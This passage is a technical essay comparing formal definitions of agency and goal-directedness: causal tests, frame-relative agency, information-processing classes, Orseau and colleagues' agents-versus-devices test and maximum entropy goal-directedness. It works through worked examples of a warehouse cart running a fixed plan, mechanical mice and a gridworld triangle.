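Modellers decide whether to include the maker when they choose their variables, and Kenton and colleagues give a small example in Appendix C. A blueprint $B$ determines how a workshop builds a thermometer $T$, which determines whether the reading $C$ is correct. Three modellers of this chain each include different variables.

To put numbers on the example (the paper has none), let the freezing and boiling marks be 180 mm apart, with $n$ degrees between them. The gap between neighbouring marks should then be $180/n$ mm. The blueprint gives a number $b$, and the workshop reads it in units of $k$ mm, so it builds a gap of $kb$. A designer who wants correct readings writes

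$$b = \frac{180}{kn}.$$

For a Celsius thermometer and a workshop that works in millimetres, $b$ is 1.8. If customers switch to Fahrenheit, with 180 degrees between the marks, the designer writes 1. If the scale stays Celsius but the workshop starts reading blueprints in tenths of a millimetre, the designer writes 18, and the gap on the finished thermometer is still 1.8 mm.

The first modeller includes all three variables. The blueprint responds to the temperature scale and the workshop's convention. The workshop's rule, "build a gap of $kb$", does not respond to the scale or to the blueprint's purpose. The algorithm labels the blueprint as a decision and the correct reading as its utility.

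The second modeller leaves out the blueprint, so the rule for the thermometer has to describe which thermometers the workshop produces. Those thermometers have a gap of $180/n$, which does respond to the scale, so the thermometer becomes the decision. Kenton and colleagues see no contradiction, because $\widetilde{T}$ represents the relation between a blueprint and a thermometer in the first model and the overall distribution of thermometers in the second.

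The third modeller includes the blueprint and the thermometer but leaves out the reading. The blueprint is again a decision, but its utility is now the thermometer, as if the designer wanted gaps of 1.8 mm for their own sake.

For the warehouse cart, the list corresponds to the blueprint, the drive to the thermometer, and the box on the right shelf to the correct reading. Suppose the shelf stood two metres further along its aisle and the program accounted for this, so that the last stretch of the drive was six metres instead of four. The drive responded to the shelf if "the drive" means the cart's movements, which changed, but not if it means the way the motors turn lines into movements, which did not change.

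An auditor who logs the lists and wheel movements but not the positions of the shelves is like the third modeller. If a mechanic swaps the cart's left and right motors and enters the change in the program, the program swaps the turns in its lists, and the auditor concludes that the program is aiming for a path of a certain shape. That conclusion fails if somebody moves a shelf, because the program then plans a path of a different shape.

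Modellers aren't free to produce any verdict they like. A theorem by Jørgensen and colleagues on coarser descriptions implies that regrouping the steps of the drive is not enough to turn it into a decision. To do that, the modeller has to remove the plan from the model, which makes the planner's rule part of the rule for the drive.

### Learning in context with frozen weights

The table is based on the assumption that a frozen network has a frozen rule. That is true of the nose, which carries nothing over from one attempt to the next. It is less obvious for a large language model, whose output depends on its *context*, the text it has received and produced so far. Suppose such a model steers the cart by camera and someone swaps the motors overnight. The model commands a left turn, and the next picture shows that the cart has turned right. From then on, with its weights unchanged, the model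 commands "right" whenever the cart needs to go left.

*Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026) gives a formula for this kind of adaptation. Let $C_t$ be the context at attempt $t$, a text that records each earlier attempt and its reward. A model with weights $\theta$ and a task description $x$ then follows the policy $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, C_t)$, which can change between attempts even though $\theta$ does not.

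One objection to the causal test is that its verdict depends on which process we choose as the mechanism, and the definition doesn't specify which to use. If the mechanism variable is the whole function from contexts to actions, it never changes, and the model that steers the cart is no more an agent than the thermostat. If it is the policy at attempt $t$, it responds to the swapped motors and the model can pass the test.

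Testing both readings on simpler systems helps somewhat in choosing between them. The strict reading, on which a fixed function disqualifies a system, rules out far too much. A bandit algorithm is a fixed program that turns a record of past rewards into a choice, yet Kenton and colleagues label its choice a decision. The warehouse program would also fail, because its rule, "search the map and return the shortest route", is the same on every job, so even its planning would involve no agency.

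Even on the generous reading, the thermostat fails the second test for a terminal edge, which cuts a variable off from its effects. One could call "on" the thermostat's current policy, since it changes with the room. But if someone disconnects the heater, the thermostat still switches to "on" when the room gets cold, so its response doesn't depend on what the switch brings about. The nose fails in the same way, because it heads towards the smell even on a floor where its heading makes no difference.

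Some fixed programs do pass. Let a third mechanical mouse, with no nose, repeat its last choice if it found cheese and switch if it did not. At the original settings, going right succeeds with probability 0.70 and going left with probability 0.30. After a right turn, the mouse goes right again with probability 0.70, and after a left turn it switches to the right with probability 0.70. It therefore goes right on 70 per cent of its attempts and finds the cheese with probability

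$$0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.58.$$

If someone reverses the odds of the cheese between two attempts, the mouse's next choice still reflects the old odds, and it succeeds with probability $0.7 \times 0.3 + 0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.42$. On every later attempt, the mouse goes left with probability 0.70 and succeeds with probability 0.58 again. If the floor instead carries the mouse to the right-hand square whatever it chooses, both choices succeed equally often, and in the long run the mouse goes each way half the time at any odds strictly between 0 and 1. The share of right turns therefore responds to the odds only when the mouse's choice affects where it ends up, as a terminal edge requires. The theorem doesn't guarantee this result, because it assumes optimal agents, and always going right would succeed more often than 0.58 at the original odds. But the experiments still give a clear result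 for the mouse's fixed, two-line rule.

I would not call the objection harmless after this, but it does less damage than it first seems to.

 The strict reading eliminates planners along with thermostats, while the generous one admits systems that learn from consequences and still keeps the thermostat out.

Some planners also fail the second test. A route finder that accepts only a map and a shelf number keeps producing routes when the cart's motors are dead, because it has no input for that fact. A planner whose input includes a description of what each action does can find that no action changes anything. A user can tell a language model that the motors are dead, and MacDermott and colleagues likewise note that such models can learn some things from the prompt.

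Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, build on the same causal definition and take the generous view. Their "functional agency" requires a system to generate actions towards an objective using information from its environment, to represent how actions relate to outcomes, and to adapt when that relation changes. They grade each ability. A thermostat does not adapt, a language model shows "contextual" adaptation without changing its parameters, a robotic gripper that updates its own grasping policy shows "parametric" adaptation, and a human can reconsider how to learn. The executor of a fixed list has none of the three abilities, since it uses no information from its environment even to generate actions.

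They also credit self-driving cars with contextual adaptation, but the generous reading is less clear in that case. Suppose a frozen driving policy brakes earlier on wet roads because its training included wet roads. Braking has different consequences in the rain, but the policy only has to detect the water, much as the nose only has to detect the cheese. A better test would be a change that training did not cover, such as brakes that respond half a second late.

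Experiments suggest that a model can adapt substantially without changing its weights. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) compares 14 ways of adapting a small language model to 109 tasks in four environments, where experience from one task can help with the next. The best method that only managed the context raised the average success rate from 28.8 to 49.4 per cent. Adding weight updates through reinforcement learning raised it to 51.6 per cent, so 20.6 of the 22.8 points came with the weights frozen. This comparison measures how well a model reuses experience in a stable environment, not whether it responds when its actions start to have different effects. *Zeva* (2026) addresses such changes more directly. It describes a robot policy with fixed parameters that attempts a task several times under varying physical conditions and uses the recorded effects of its earlier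 actions to guide later ones.

A model can adapt in context without adapting for the sake of an outcome. *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* argues that a model given a plain record of attempts and rewards behaves more like a system copying examples than one reinforcing what worked. A pure imitator whose context contained twenty right turns would turn right again even if all twenty had failed. An experimenter could test for this by keeping the recorded moves and reversing the rewards. If the next move stays the same, there is no terminal edge from the reward.

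None of this helps a fixed plan. When a language model writes the cart's list in advance, its context is complete before the cart moves, so it can't record how the cart behaves with its motors swapped.

### Agency relative to a frame

Abel and colleagues argue that agency is relative to a frame, and their argument includes the same two readings of a frozen policy. A policy that maps each state to an action adapts if any change in output counts as adapting, but not if the mapping itself has to change, because it always does the same thing in the same state. They quote the engineer Lotfi Zadeh's 1963 remark that every system is adaptive with respect to something, and conclude that an observer has to decide which changes matter.

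Abel and colleagues' other arguments have the same form. A person's stick can count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings, depending on the activity. The cart could likewise count as part of the planner, although the program no longer runs and so cannot move the cart as a person moves a stick. A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 °C can count as having the goal of doing so. When a wrecking ball knocks over a wall, one could describe falling as the wall's action, but they think it better to treat the ball and its operator as the source, because the energy came from them. Energy is a poor guide to the cart, whose battery supplies all the power for the drive while the program determines where it goes. To identify the source of action, Abel and colleagues rely on Kenton and colleagues, whose labels depend on the choice of variables.

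They call the choice of frame arbitrary, and they leave the formal definition of a frame and the proof of their claim to later work. "Arbitrary" seems too strong, because some frames predict better than others. Jørgensen and colleagues measured this in a simulation where 1,000 citizens across five countries vote on how much their country may pollute. They shifted the citizens' preferences and tested how well a simpler model, which treated each country as a single agent, predicted the resulting pollution compared with a baseline that predicted no change.

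When countries used a voting scheme designed to make honesty the best strategy (the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism), the single-agent model had 95 per cent less error than the baseline. Under median voting, it had 88.6 per cent less. When a randomly chosen citizen decided for everyone, it had 9.3 per cent more. An observer may still describe a country as an agent in that last case, but doing so makes the predictions worse. Treating planner and cart as one agent can be tested in the same way, and it fails when new information arrives too late to be included in the plan.

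### Three classes of information processing

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, reject frame-dependence because it makes agency a property of the observer's perspective. They also distrust behaviour as evidence, since very different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. They look for a measurable property of the system itself, and sort systems by how the output $R$ depends on the input $I$, with $\varepsilon$ as random noise:

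- **Class I:** $R(t) = \alpha(t)I(t) + \varepsilon(t)$. The system scales its input by a factor $\alpha$ that does not depend on the input. It has no memory, and apart from the noise one could work out the input from the output.
- **Class II:** $R(t) = \mathcal{T}[I(t)] + \varepsilon(t)$. The system transforms its input, possibly using a memory of earlier inputs, but the transformation $\mathcal{T}$ stays fixed.
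- **Class III:** $R_t = \mathcal{T}_t[I_t] + \varepsilon_t$ and $\mathcal{T}_{t+1} = \mathcal{G}(\mathcal{T}_t, R_t)$. The transformation itself changes, in a way that depends on the system's own output.

They hold that only Class III systems can be agents, and that belonging to Class III is not enough to make a system one.

To show the difference, they simulated three devices with an oscillating input. The first was a switch that alternates between two scaling factors. The second was a memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through it. The third was a memristor that also adjusts its sensitivity and baseline to its recent activity. When they plotted output against input, the switch produced straight lines, the plain memristor produced a repeating loop, and the adaptive one produced a loop that gradually drifted. They take the loop as a sign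 of memory and the drift as a sign that the transformation is changing.

This scheme separates the two rows of the earlier table, which the causal test could not do. The cart with the list belongs in Class I, since anyone watching the drive could reconstruct the list. The cart with a frozen camera policy belongs in Class II, where Kagan and colleagues put feedback control systems. Neither cart meets their condition for agency.

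Their classes also depend on modelling choices. They put classical on/off thermostats in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats in Class II, though a bang-bang controller also switches fully on or off. The switch that represents a thermostat in their simulation follows a clock and ignores its input, unlike a real thermostat.

The boundary between Class II and Class III has a deeper problem. The plain memristor's response changes with its internal state, but Kagan and colleagues call its transformation fixed because the equation governing the state never changes. The equations that govern the adaptive memristor's sensitivity and baseline never change either. If we count those two quantities as part of the state, the adaptive memristor also has a fixed transformation. In general, let $S_t$ be a complete description of $\mathcal{T}_t$. Then

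$$R_t = F(S_t, I_t) + \varepsilon_t, \qquad S_{t+1} = H(S_t, R_t),$$

where $F$ and $H$ are fixed. Any Class III system is thus a Class II system with a larger memory. In the simulated device, sensitivity and baseline do change more slowly than the rest of the state, which is a physical difference, but slowness comes in degrees. Someone has to decide where the state ends and the rule begins, just as with the language model and its context.

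The recursion for Class III also contains the system's output but not that output's effects on the world. A spring that loosens a little with every use changes its response through its own activity, whatever the spring is for. Kagan and colleagues can accept this, because they offer only a necessary condition, but it means their condition and the causal test concern different things.

### Agency at planning time only

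The causal test supports the view that the agency in the warehouse lies only at planning time, provided that the model includes the list and the planner can learn what the cart's actions do. By the same reasoning, a frozen driving network that learns nothing in context has agency only at training time. Anyone who finds that hard to accept, because the network is avoiding a pallet right now, needs a reason other than this test for denying agency to the cart with the list.

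On Abel and colleagues' view, the conclusion is incomplete without a frame. It holds if the boundary encloses only the program, with the list as its output. If the boundary encloses both the program and the cart, the drive is part of what the agent does, even though the agent made all its choices beforehand. The choice of boundary depends partly on what one wants to predict. Anyone worried about pallets that arrive after planning has good reason to treat the program and the cart separately.

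If we treat each job as one input and one output, the scheme of Kagan and colleagues rules out a shortest-path program as an agent even while it plans. The program returns the same list for the same map, no matter how many lists it has written before, so its transformation is fixed and it falls in Class II. It could qualify only if its earlier plans changed how it planned, for example if it began to avoid aisles where it had already sent many carts. Any agency would then belong to the planner over a series of jobs, and a program that wrote a single plan before the operator switched it off would never have had any.

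## A replayed route to a balloon: the agent-or-device test

Suppose someone has a recording of the warehouse cart's drive but no access to the program that planned it. They can't report a pallet to the planner and see whether the list changes, as the causal test requires, or open the cart to see how it processes information. They know only what was in front of the cart at each step and what the cart did next. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) defines agency for an observer in this position by turning Dennett's intentional stance into a calculation of the probability that a system is an agent, given a record of its behaviour.

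### Devices, agents and Bayes' rule

In this definition, a *device* is a system described directly by its input-output rule, such as "if the room is below 20 °C, switch on". An *agent* is a system described by the function it optimises, such as "keep the room near 20 °C". Any system can be described both ways, so the test is which description explains its behaviour better. A thermostat is a borderline case because both descriptions are about equally simple. A falling stone is a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why its path is a parabola. The policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is at the other extreme. It only reacts to the position on the board, but a list of its weights is enormous and "it wants to win at Go" is short, so it is much more natural to describe it as an agent. Kenton and colleagues, however, generally don't count a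 frozen network like this as an agent.

The system receives inputs $x$ and returns outputs $y$, one per time step. The observer starts with a set of possible devices $d$, each of which assigns a probability to the outputs given the inputs, and a set of possible goals $u$. Every device has a prior weight $w_d$ and every goal a prior weight $w_u$. If $\pi_u(y \mid x)$ is the probability that an agent with goal $u$ would have produced these outputs, the two mixtures are

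$$M_d(y\mid x)=\sum_d w_d\,d(y\mid x), \qquad M_g(y\mid x)=\sum_u w_u\,\pi_u(y\mid x).$$

The observer considers agents and devices equally likely beforehand, so Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{agent}\mid x,y)=\frac{M_g(y\mid x)}{M_g(y\mid x)+M_d(y\mid x)}.$$

To calculate $\pi_u$, Orseau and colleagues assume that an agent takes a best action for its goal with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and some other action with probability $\varepsilon$. The observer doesn't know $\varepsilon$ and averages over all values from 0 to 1. Suppose there are $A$ possible actions, of which $b_t$ are equally good best actions at step $t$, and the system takes a best action on $T^+$ of its $T$ steps. Then

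$$\pi_u(y\mid x)=\prod_{\text{best}}\frac{1}{b_t}\;\prod_{\text{not best}}\frac{1}{A-b_t}\;\cdot\;\frac{1}{T+1}\binom{T}{T^+}^{-1}.$$

The first product is over the steps with a best action, and the second is over the rest. The last two factors come from averaging over $\varepsilon$. The first product makes a vague goal a poor explanation. For example, any behaviour maximises a constant reward, so all four moves in a grid are equally good and each has a probability of one quarter. A goal that singles out the right move explains the behaviour much better.

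### Scripted routes in a gridworld

Orseau and colleagues tried the test on a triangle that moves up, down, left or right through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. There are four possible goals, one for each balloon. The devices react to a *context*, which consists of the triangle's last move and whatever occupies the next cell in that direction. If $T_c$ is the number of visits to context $c$ and $T_{c,i}$ the number of times the triangle took action $i$ there, the device mixture is

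$$M_d(y\mid x)=\prod_c\frac{(A-1)!\,\prod_i T_{c,i}!}{(T_c+A-1)!}.$$

This is high when the triangle does the same thing every time it is in the same context.

Each result is a negative log likelihood, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that a mixture gives to the triangle's moves. Lower is better, and a difference of $\Delta$ corresponds to odds of $e^{\Delta}$ to 1.

| What the triangle did | Device | Agent |
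|---|---|---|
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Took 66 steps to the blue balloon, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Set off for one balloon, then switched to another | 64.49 | 30.30 |
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Followed the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

The odds are about 940 to 1 that the triangle heading for the magenta balloon is an agent, and nearly 300 million to 1 that the triangle running in circles is a device. The roundabout trip to the blue balloon also favors the agent description, because a random walk would be very unlikely to get there. For the route that changes destination, Orseau and colleagues let the agent switch goals at step $t$ with probability $1/(t+1)$. An agent limited to one goal scores 92.14 on that route, which is worse than the device's score.

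The experimenter supplied the sequence of actions for each route, and the triangle only followed it. In the terms used here, the triangle was an executor every time, and it worked the same way whether it was going to a balloon or round in circles. Yet the test classified it as an agent on some runs and a device on others. The difference must come from the sequences, and so from whatever produced them.

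### Ten moves down a corridor

A small example makes it possible to follow the odds by hand. It uses the agent formula above, but the example and its results are not from the paper. A planner writes a route to the magenta balloon that includes a long, straight corridor, and an observer records ten moves there. At each step exactly one of the four moves is best, and the triangle always takes it. With $T = T^+ = 10$, the probability of these moves for an agent that wants the magenta balloon is 1/11. That goal has a prior weight of 1/4, so the agent likelihood is

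$$\frac14\times\frac1{11}=\frac1{44}.$$

The other three balloons add almost nothing if they lie in other directions.

For a fixed plan, the natural alternative to the agent hypothesis is a device that plays an arbitrary string of ten moves, whatever it encounters. There are $4^{10}$ such strings, so the likelihood of this one is 1 in 1,048,576, and the odds favour the agent by about 24,000 to 1. The agent hypothesis also gives a shorter description. Specifying ten moves with four options each takes 20 bits, while specifying which balloon the agent wants and allowing for its unknown reliability takes only about 5.5.

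The string player is an addition to the paper's device class, and the 24,000 to 1 assumes that the observer considers no other device. The paper's own devices do much better in a straight corridor. If the next cell is empty every time and the triangle was already moving in the same direction, all ten moves occur in one context, and the device likelihood is

$$\frac{3!\times10!}{13!}=\frac1{286}.$$

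The odds for the agent are then only 6.5 to 1. A string player is more useful where the same context requires different moves at different times. It would give any list of 100 moves a score of $100\ln 4 \approx 138.6$, which is better than both scores for the random walk in the table.

Knowledge of the plan changes the odds even more. An observer who has read the list can predict every move with certainty, so the device "plays this list" has a likelihood of 1 and is favoured over the agent by 44 to 1. An observer who only suspects this list, and gives it a prior weight of 1/44 (about 2.3 per cent) among the devices, already gets even odds between the two explanations. Orseau and colleagues accept that the result depends on what the observer knows, since their probability is explicitly subjective. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) contrasts its approach with one that tries to distinguish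 agents from non-agents and assumes that both classes are already well defined. In the corridor, the observer's choice of devices alone moves the odds from 24,000 to 1 for the agent to 44 to 1 against.

Later measures also make a comparison, but between different quantities. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, describe the test as the work closest to their own score, maximum entropy goal-directedness. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, take the probability that optimising a randomly drawn reward function produces a given policy and divide it by the probability of picking that policy at random. Some of their environments have ten states and four actions, so the probability of picking any given policy at random is 1 in $4^{10}$, the same as the string player assigns to ten moves. But a policy in their sense specifies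 an action for every state, including states the system never visits. A fixed plan specifies an action only for each step, so it doesn't determine what to do in a cell off the route, and a recording can't supply that information.

### Moving the balloon after planning

Now suppose a side passage opens off the corridor halfway along. Once the plan is fixed, someone moves the magenta balloon into the passage, and the triangle replays the list. The first five moves are still best, but the other five take the triangle past the turning. For the moved balloon alone, the agent likelihood is

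$$\frac14\times\frac1{11}\times\frac1{252}\times\frac1{3^5}\approx\frac1{2{,}694{,}000},$$

where 252 is the number of ways to choose five steps out of ten. The string player still has a likelihood of 1 in 1,048,576, so the odds are now about 2.6 to 1 for the device.

The full agent mixture also includes the other three balloons, which matter when the likelihoods are this small. If none of the ten moves is best for any of them, they raise the agent likelihood enough to give odds of 1.6 to 1 for the agent. If two of the moves are best for each, the odds are 1.6 to 1 for the device. Ten wrong moves can count in favour of a goal because the average over $\varepsilon$ includes agents that almost always avoid the best action. On this one run, the test can't really distinguish an agent from a string player.

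With the paper's own devices, the ten moves still occur in one context, so the device likelihood is still 1/286. If only the moved balloon counts, the odds are about 9,400 to 1 for the device. Whichever devices the observer considers, moving the balloon makes the magenta explanation about 61,000 times less likely.

This result also depends on how the goal is described. The list still leads to the cell where the balloon used to be. If the observer adds that cell to the possible goals and weights all five equally, the agent likelihood goes back up to 1/55, and the odds favor an agent over the string player by about 19,000 to 1. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, call this the problem of granularity. A mouse that goes for the cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just not to be hungry. They conclude that goal-directedness isn't an objective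 property and that measuring it only indicates how well a formal model fits a system.

Different interventions can help separate the candidate goals. If someone blocks the corridor halfway along instead of moving the balloon, an agent that wants either the balloon or the cell would look for another way. The triangle with the list keeps pushing against the barrier, which serves neither goal. An observer with only one recording can't choose the intervention.

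### Accidental success and very short plans

Kenton and colleagues describe the agent-or-device test as checking whether a goal compresses the behaviour, and they raise two objections to it. One is that when few behaviours are possible, as with a single choice between left and right, every policy already has a very short description, so a goal can't shorten it.

The formulas bear this out for the mouse on the ice. Suppose the observer considers one goal, the cheese, and one context with two actions, and sees the mouse make the better choice on $k$ of $T$ attempts. Both likelihoods are then

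$$\frac{1}{T+1}\binom{T}{k}^{-1},$$

so the odds remain even no matter how often the mouse goes right. The causal test, in contrast, identifies the mouse as an agent as soon as it switches sides in response to new odds. Short plans have a similar problem. With four moves, four goals and the paper's devices, the odds in a straight corridor are $(T+2)(T+3)/24$ to 1 for the agent, so the device is ahead for the first two moves and the agent from the third. For a plan of hundreds of moves this objection has little force.

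The other objection is that the test depends only on what a system actually does, so it may classify something as an agent because its behaviour happens to be optimal, like the rock in the pipe. In the corridor, a random list of ten moves matches the best route about once in a million draws. The high odds for the agent reflect how unlikely such an accident is, and here they favour the right answer, since the planner chose every move to reach the balloon. If somebody had instead generated a few million random lists and kept one that worked, the selection would explain its success, much as training does for a frozen network. A rock can more easily fit a pipe by chance, because only one measurement has to match and there are many rocks and many pipes.

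But ruling out luck does not rule out every goal that could explain the list. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) assume a theorist who has more than a recording of the system and knows how it would respond to any sequence of inputs. Even so, they prove that every deterministic policy is the unique optimum for some combination of goal and environment, because one can always imagine a world in which any other behaviour would lose all chance of success. They call this "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" and present it as a challenge for the Bayesian approach of Orseau and colleagues.

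A fixed plan is an easy case of the theorem, with the goal "make these ten moves in this order". But that goal takes 20 bits to specify, the same as the string itself, so it gives no shorter a description than the string player does. The goal of reaching the magenta balloon gives a shorter one. The Bayesian test can meet the challenge here only because it favours goals with short descriptions or is restricted to a few goals from the start. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't yet identify the better attributions, and they doubt that a goal like "exactly these moves" is often useful for explaining a real agent.

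Weighting the descriptions is harder when the observer considers all computable devices. Orseau and colleagues first weight each device by $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the length of its program in bits. But a fairly short program can search for the best route to any goal, so any agent also has a fairly short description as a device. They suggest a *speed prior*, which also penalises computation time. This favours a list of actions, which is long but quick to play, over a search program, which is short but slow. However, the agent description isn't penalised for the computation its planning would take, so almost everything may start to look like an agent. To counter this, they suggest an extra penalty on goals, for example a weight of $2^{-2\ell(u)}$ instead of $2^{-\ell(u)}$. They don't derive the factor of two, and the gridworld experiments don't test it, since the four goals there have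 equal weights.

### A trace of the planner

Whether the test is wrong to call a replayed route the work of an agent depends on which system the observer means. Orseau and colleagues assume "a clearly identified system", which in their experiments is the triangle. If the question is whether the triangle's moves came from a process aiming for the balloon, "agent" is correct, and the test has found a trace of the planner. If the question is whether the triangle would go round a new obstacle, "agent" is wrong, and a single successful run contains no evidence that could correct it. Misleading evidence can also count against the planner. Kagan and colleagues observe that the best poker player may lose through bad luck. Similarly, when the balloon moves too late, the recording contains five wrong moves even though the planner planned well.

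The observer can separate the two questions by adding a second run and controlling when the balloon moves. The following odds, like those for the corridor, are not from the paper. Suppose the triangle first makes ten correct moves to the original balloon, and then someone moves the balloon into the side passage without telling the planner. The triangle replays the list, so 15 of its 20 moves are best. The agent likelihood is

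$$\frac14\times\frac1{21}\times\frac1{15{,}504}\times\frac1{3^5}\approx\frac1{316{,}000{,}000}.$$

A device that plays the same arbitrary string of moves on both runs still has a likelihood of 1 in 1,048,576, so the odds favor the device by about 300 to 1. The other balloons no longer make the result ambiguous unless many of the moves happen to lead toward one of them.

If the planner receives news of the move in time, it writes a new list for the second run. Suppose this list also has ten moves, each the single best choice at its step. All 20 moves are then correct, and the agent likelihood is $1/4 \times 1/21 = 1/84$. A string player needs a different string for each run, so its likelihood is 1 in $4^{20}$. The odds are therefore about 13 billion to 1 in favor of the agent. The executor follows its list whether or not the planner receives the news.

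## A plan made before the cheese is placed: scoring goal-directedness

The odds in the corridor depended on which devices the observer considered. MacDermott and colleagues avoid that choice with maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), a score that measures how much better a goal predicts a system's actions than random guessing does. MEG also needs no mechanism variables. They point out that Kenton and colleagues' algorithm finds an agent in one diagram of the mouse example and none in another, depending only on whether the modeller has labelled some variables as mechanisms, while MEG gives both diagrams the same score. But the modeller still has to decide what the system can observe when it acts, and the score of a fixed plan depends heavily on that decision.

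### From a goal to a score

In the paper's example, a mouse stands on the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the left or the right with equal probability. Unlike the mouse on the ice, this one can see the cheese before moving. The modeller first hypothesizes that the move is a decision with a utility of 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

The next step is to work out what behaviour the hypothesis predicts. MacDermott and colleagues consider every level of expected utility that some policy can reach, because if the hypothesis predicted only perfect play, a clumsy mouse that wanted cheese would seem to have no goal. For each level, they take the most random policy that reaches it, which avoids assuming anything about the mouse beyond how well it does. They measure randomness by *entropy*, which is highest when all actions are equally likely and zero when one is certain.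 The policies chosen this way make up the *maximum entropy policy set*.

For a single decision, they all have the same form. In situation $s$, the probability of action $d$ is

$$\pi_\beta(d\mid s)=\frac{\exp(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid d,s])}{\sum_{d'}\exp(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid d',s])}.$$

At $\beta = 0$ the mouse is equally likely to go for the cheese or avoid it. As $\beta$ grows, it goes for the cheese more reliably, and at large negative values of $\beta$ it almost always avoids the cheese.

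Finally, the modeller finds the policy in the set that best predicts what the mouse does, and subtracts the result for random guessing:

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\pi^{\text{maxent}}}\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_D\left(\log\pi^{\text{maxent}}(D\mid \mathbf{Pa}_D)-\log\frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\right)\right].$$

Here $\pi$ is the mouse's actual policy, $\mathbf{Pa}_D$ is whatever directly influences decision $D$, such as the sight of the cheese, and $|\mathrm{dom}(D)|$ is the number of available actions. The logarithms are natural.

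Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best predictor does the same, which requires $\beta = \ln 2$, and the score is

$$0.8\ln 0.8+0.2\ln 0.2-\ln\tfrac12=-0.50+0.69=0.19.$$

A mouse that always goes towards the cheese is perfectly predictable from the goal, so it scores 0.69.

MacDermott and colleagues prove that the score lies between 0 and the sum of $\log|\mathrm{dom}(D)|$ over all decisions. A purely random policy scores 0, and a uniquely optimal policy scores the maximum, which is $\ln 2 = 0.69$ for one choice between two actions and $10\ln 4 = 13.9$ for ten choices among four actions. Rescaling the utility or adding a constant to it does not change the score.

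A system also scores 0 for any utility that its decisions can't affect. Every policy then does equally well, so the set contains only the uniform policy, which does no better than chance. This answers part of the critique by Rajcic and Søgaard. They imagine a grid with no cheese in it, and another where a black hole swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, and argue that random wandering is then indistinguishable from pursuit of the goal. They accept that the first case scores 0, but think the second may depend on how it is formalised. Under the definition, both score 0, because the mouse's choices can't affect whether it reaches the cheese. For the same reason, a delivery list for a cart with dead motors scores 0 for goal-directedness toward the shelf.

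### A plan that always says "right"

The paper doesn't score a fixed plan, so the following calculations apply its definition to a new case. A planner writes "right" on a slip before the cheese is placed, and the mouse goes whichever way is written on the slip. The cheese is placed on the right with probability $q$.

Suppose first that the modeller treats the cheese as visible to the mover and draws an arrow from the cheese to the move. A predictor that goes towards the cheese with probability $\sigma$ expects "right" with probability $\sigma$ when the cheese is on the right, and with probability $1-\sigma$ when it is on the left. Its average log probability is $q\ln\sigma+(1-q)\ln(1-\sigma)$, which is highest at $\sigma=q$. The plan's score is therefore

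$$\ln 2+q\ln q+(1-q)\ln(1-q).$$

Now suppose the modeller treats the mover as unable to see the cheese and leaves the arrow out. A policy is then a probability of going right. Unless $q$ is one half, each probability gives a different expected utility, so all of them belong to the maximum entropy set. The set therefore includes the policy of going right with certainty, which predicts the plan perfectly.

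| Chance that the cheese is on the right | Plan "right", cheese modelled as visible | Plan "right", cheese modelled as hidden | Mouse that sees and follows the cheese |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 80% | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 20% | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The bottom row looks odd, because a plan that misses the cheese four times out of five gets the same score as one that finds it four times out of five. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that MEG gives high scores to reliable failure, and defend this by saying that the score measures how unlikely a performance is to happen by accident. They also offer a version that is negative for any policy that does worse than random. In that version, the plan in the bottom row scores −0.19 and −0.69.

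The scores in the column for hidden cheese change abruptly at 50 per cent. If the cheese is on the right 51 per cent of the time, "right" is barely better than "left", yet the plan still scores 0.69. This happens because the score does not depend on the scale of the utility, so a tiny advantage counts as much as a large one.

In the 80 per cent case, the two models differ only in the arrow; the slip, the legs and the cheese are the same. With the arrow, the plan looks like the behaviour of a mouse that ignores what is in front of it a fifth of the time. Without it, the plan is the best available bet. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of environments for language model agents, defines an open-loop policy as one that depends only on the initial observation, which would support leaving the arrow out. But a modeller who wants to know whether the legs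 respond to the cheese has to include it, because the model can't represent a failure to respond without it. The 0.69 measures the planner's choice, given what the planner knew, and the 0.19 measures how well the movement tracks the cheese.

### An outdated forecast

Now suppose the planner sees the cheese and writes down which side it is on, but in 20 per cent of runs someone moves the cheese to the other side before the legs start. If the modeller draws an arrow only from the cheese's final position, the mover appears to go towards visible cheese 80 per cent of the time, like the paper's first mouse, and scores 0.19. If the arrow instead comes from the position the planner saw, the goal predicts every move and the score is 0.69. The first model alone cannot distinguish a mouse that pursues the cheese inconsistently from a planner that pursues it consistently using outdated information.

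A plan sometimes contains evidence of what the planner expected the executor to see. *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (2026) describes a short route on which an obstacle blocks either the left or the right passage, and a longer, safe route. An open-loop planner evaluates "enter, then left" and "enter, then right" separately. If each passage is equally likely to be blocked, each plan succeeds half the time. A closed-loop planner can evaluate "enter, then take whichever passage is open", which always succeeds. A planner planning for a blind cart may therefore choose the safe route, while one planning for a cart that will look will choose the short route.

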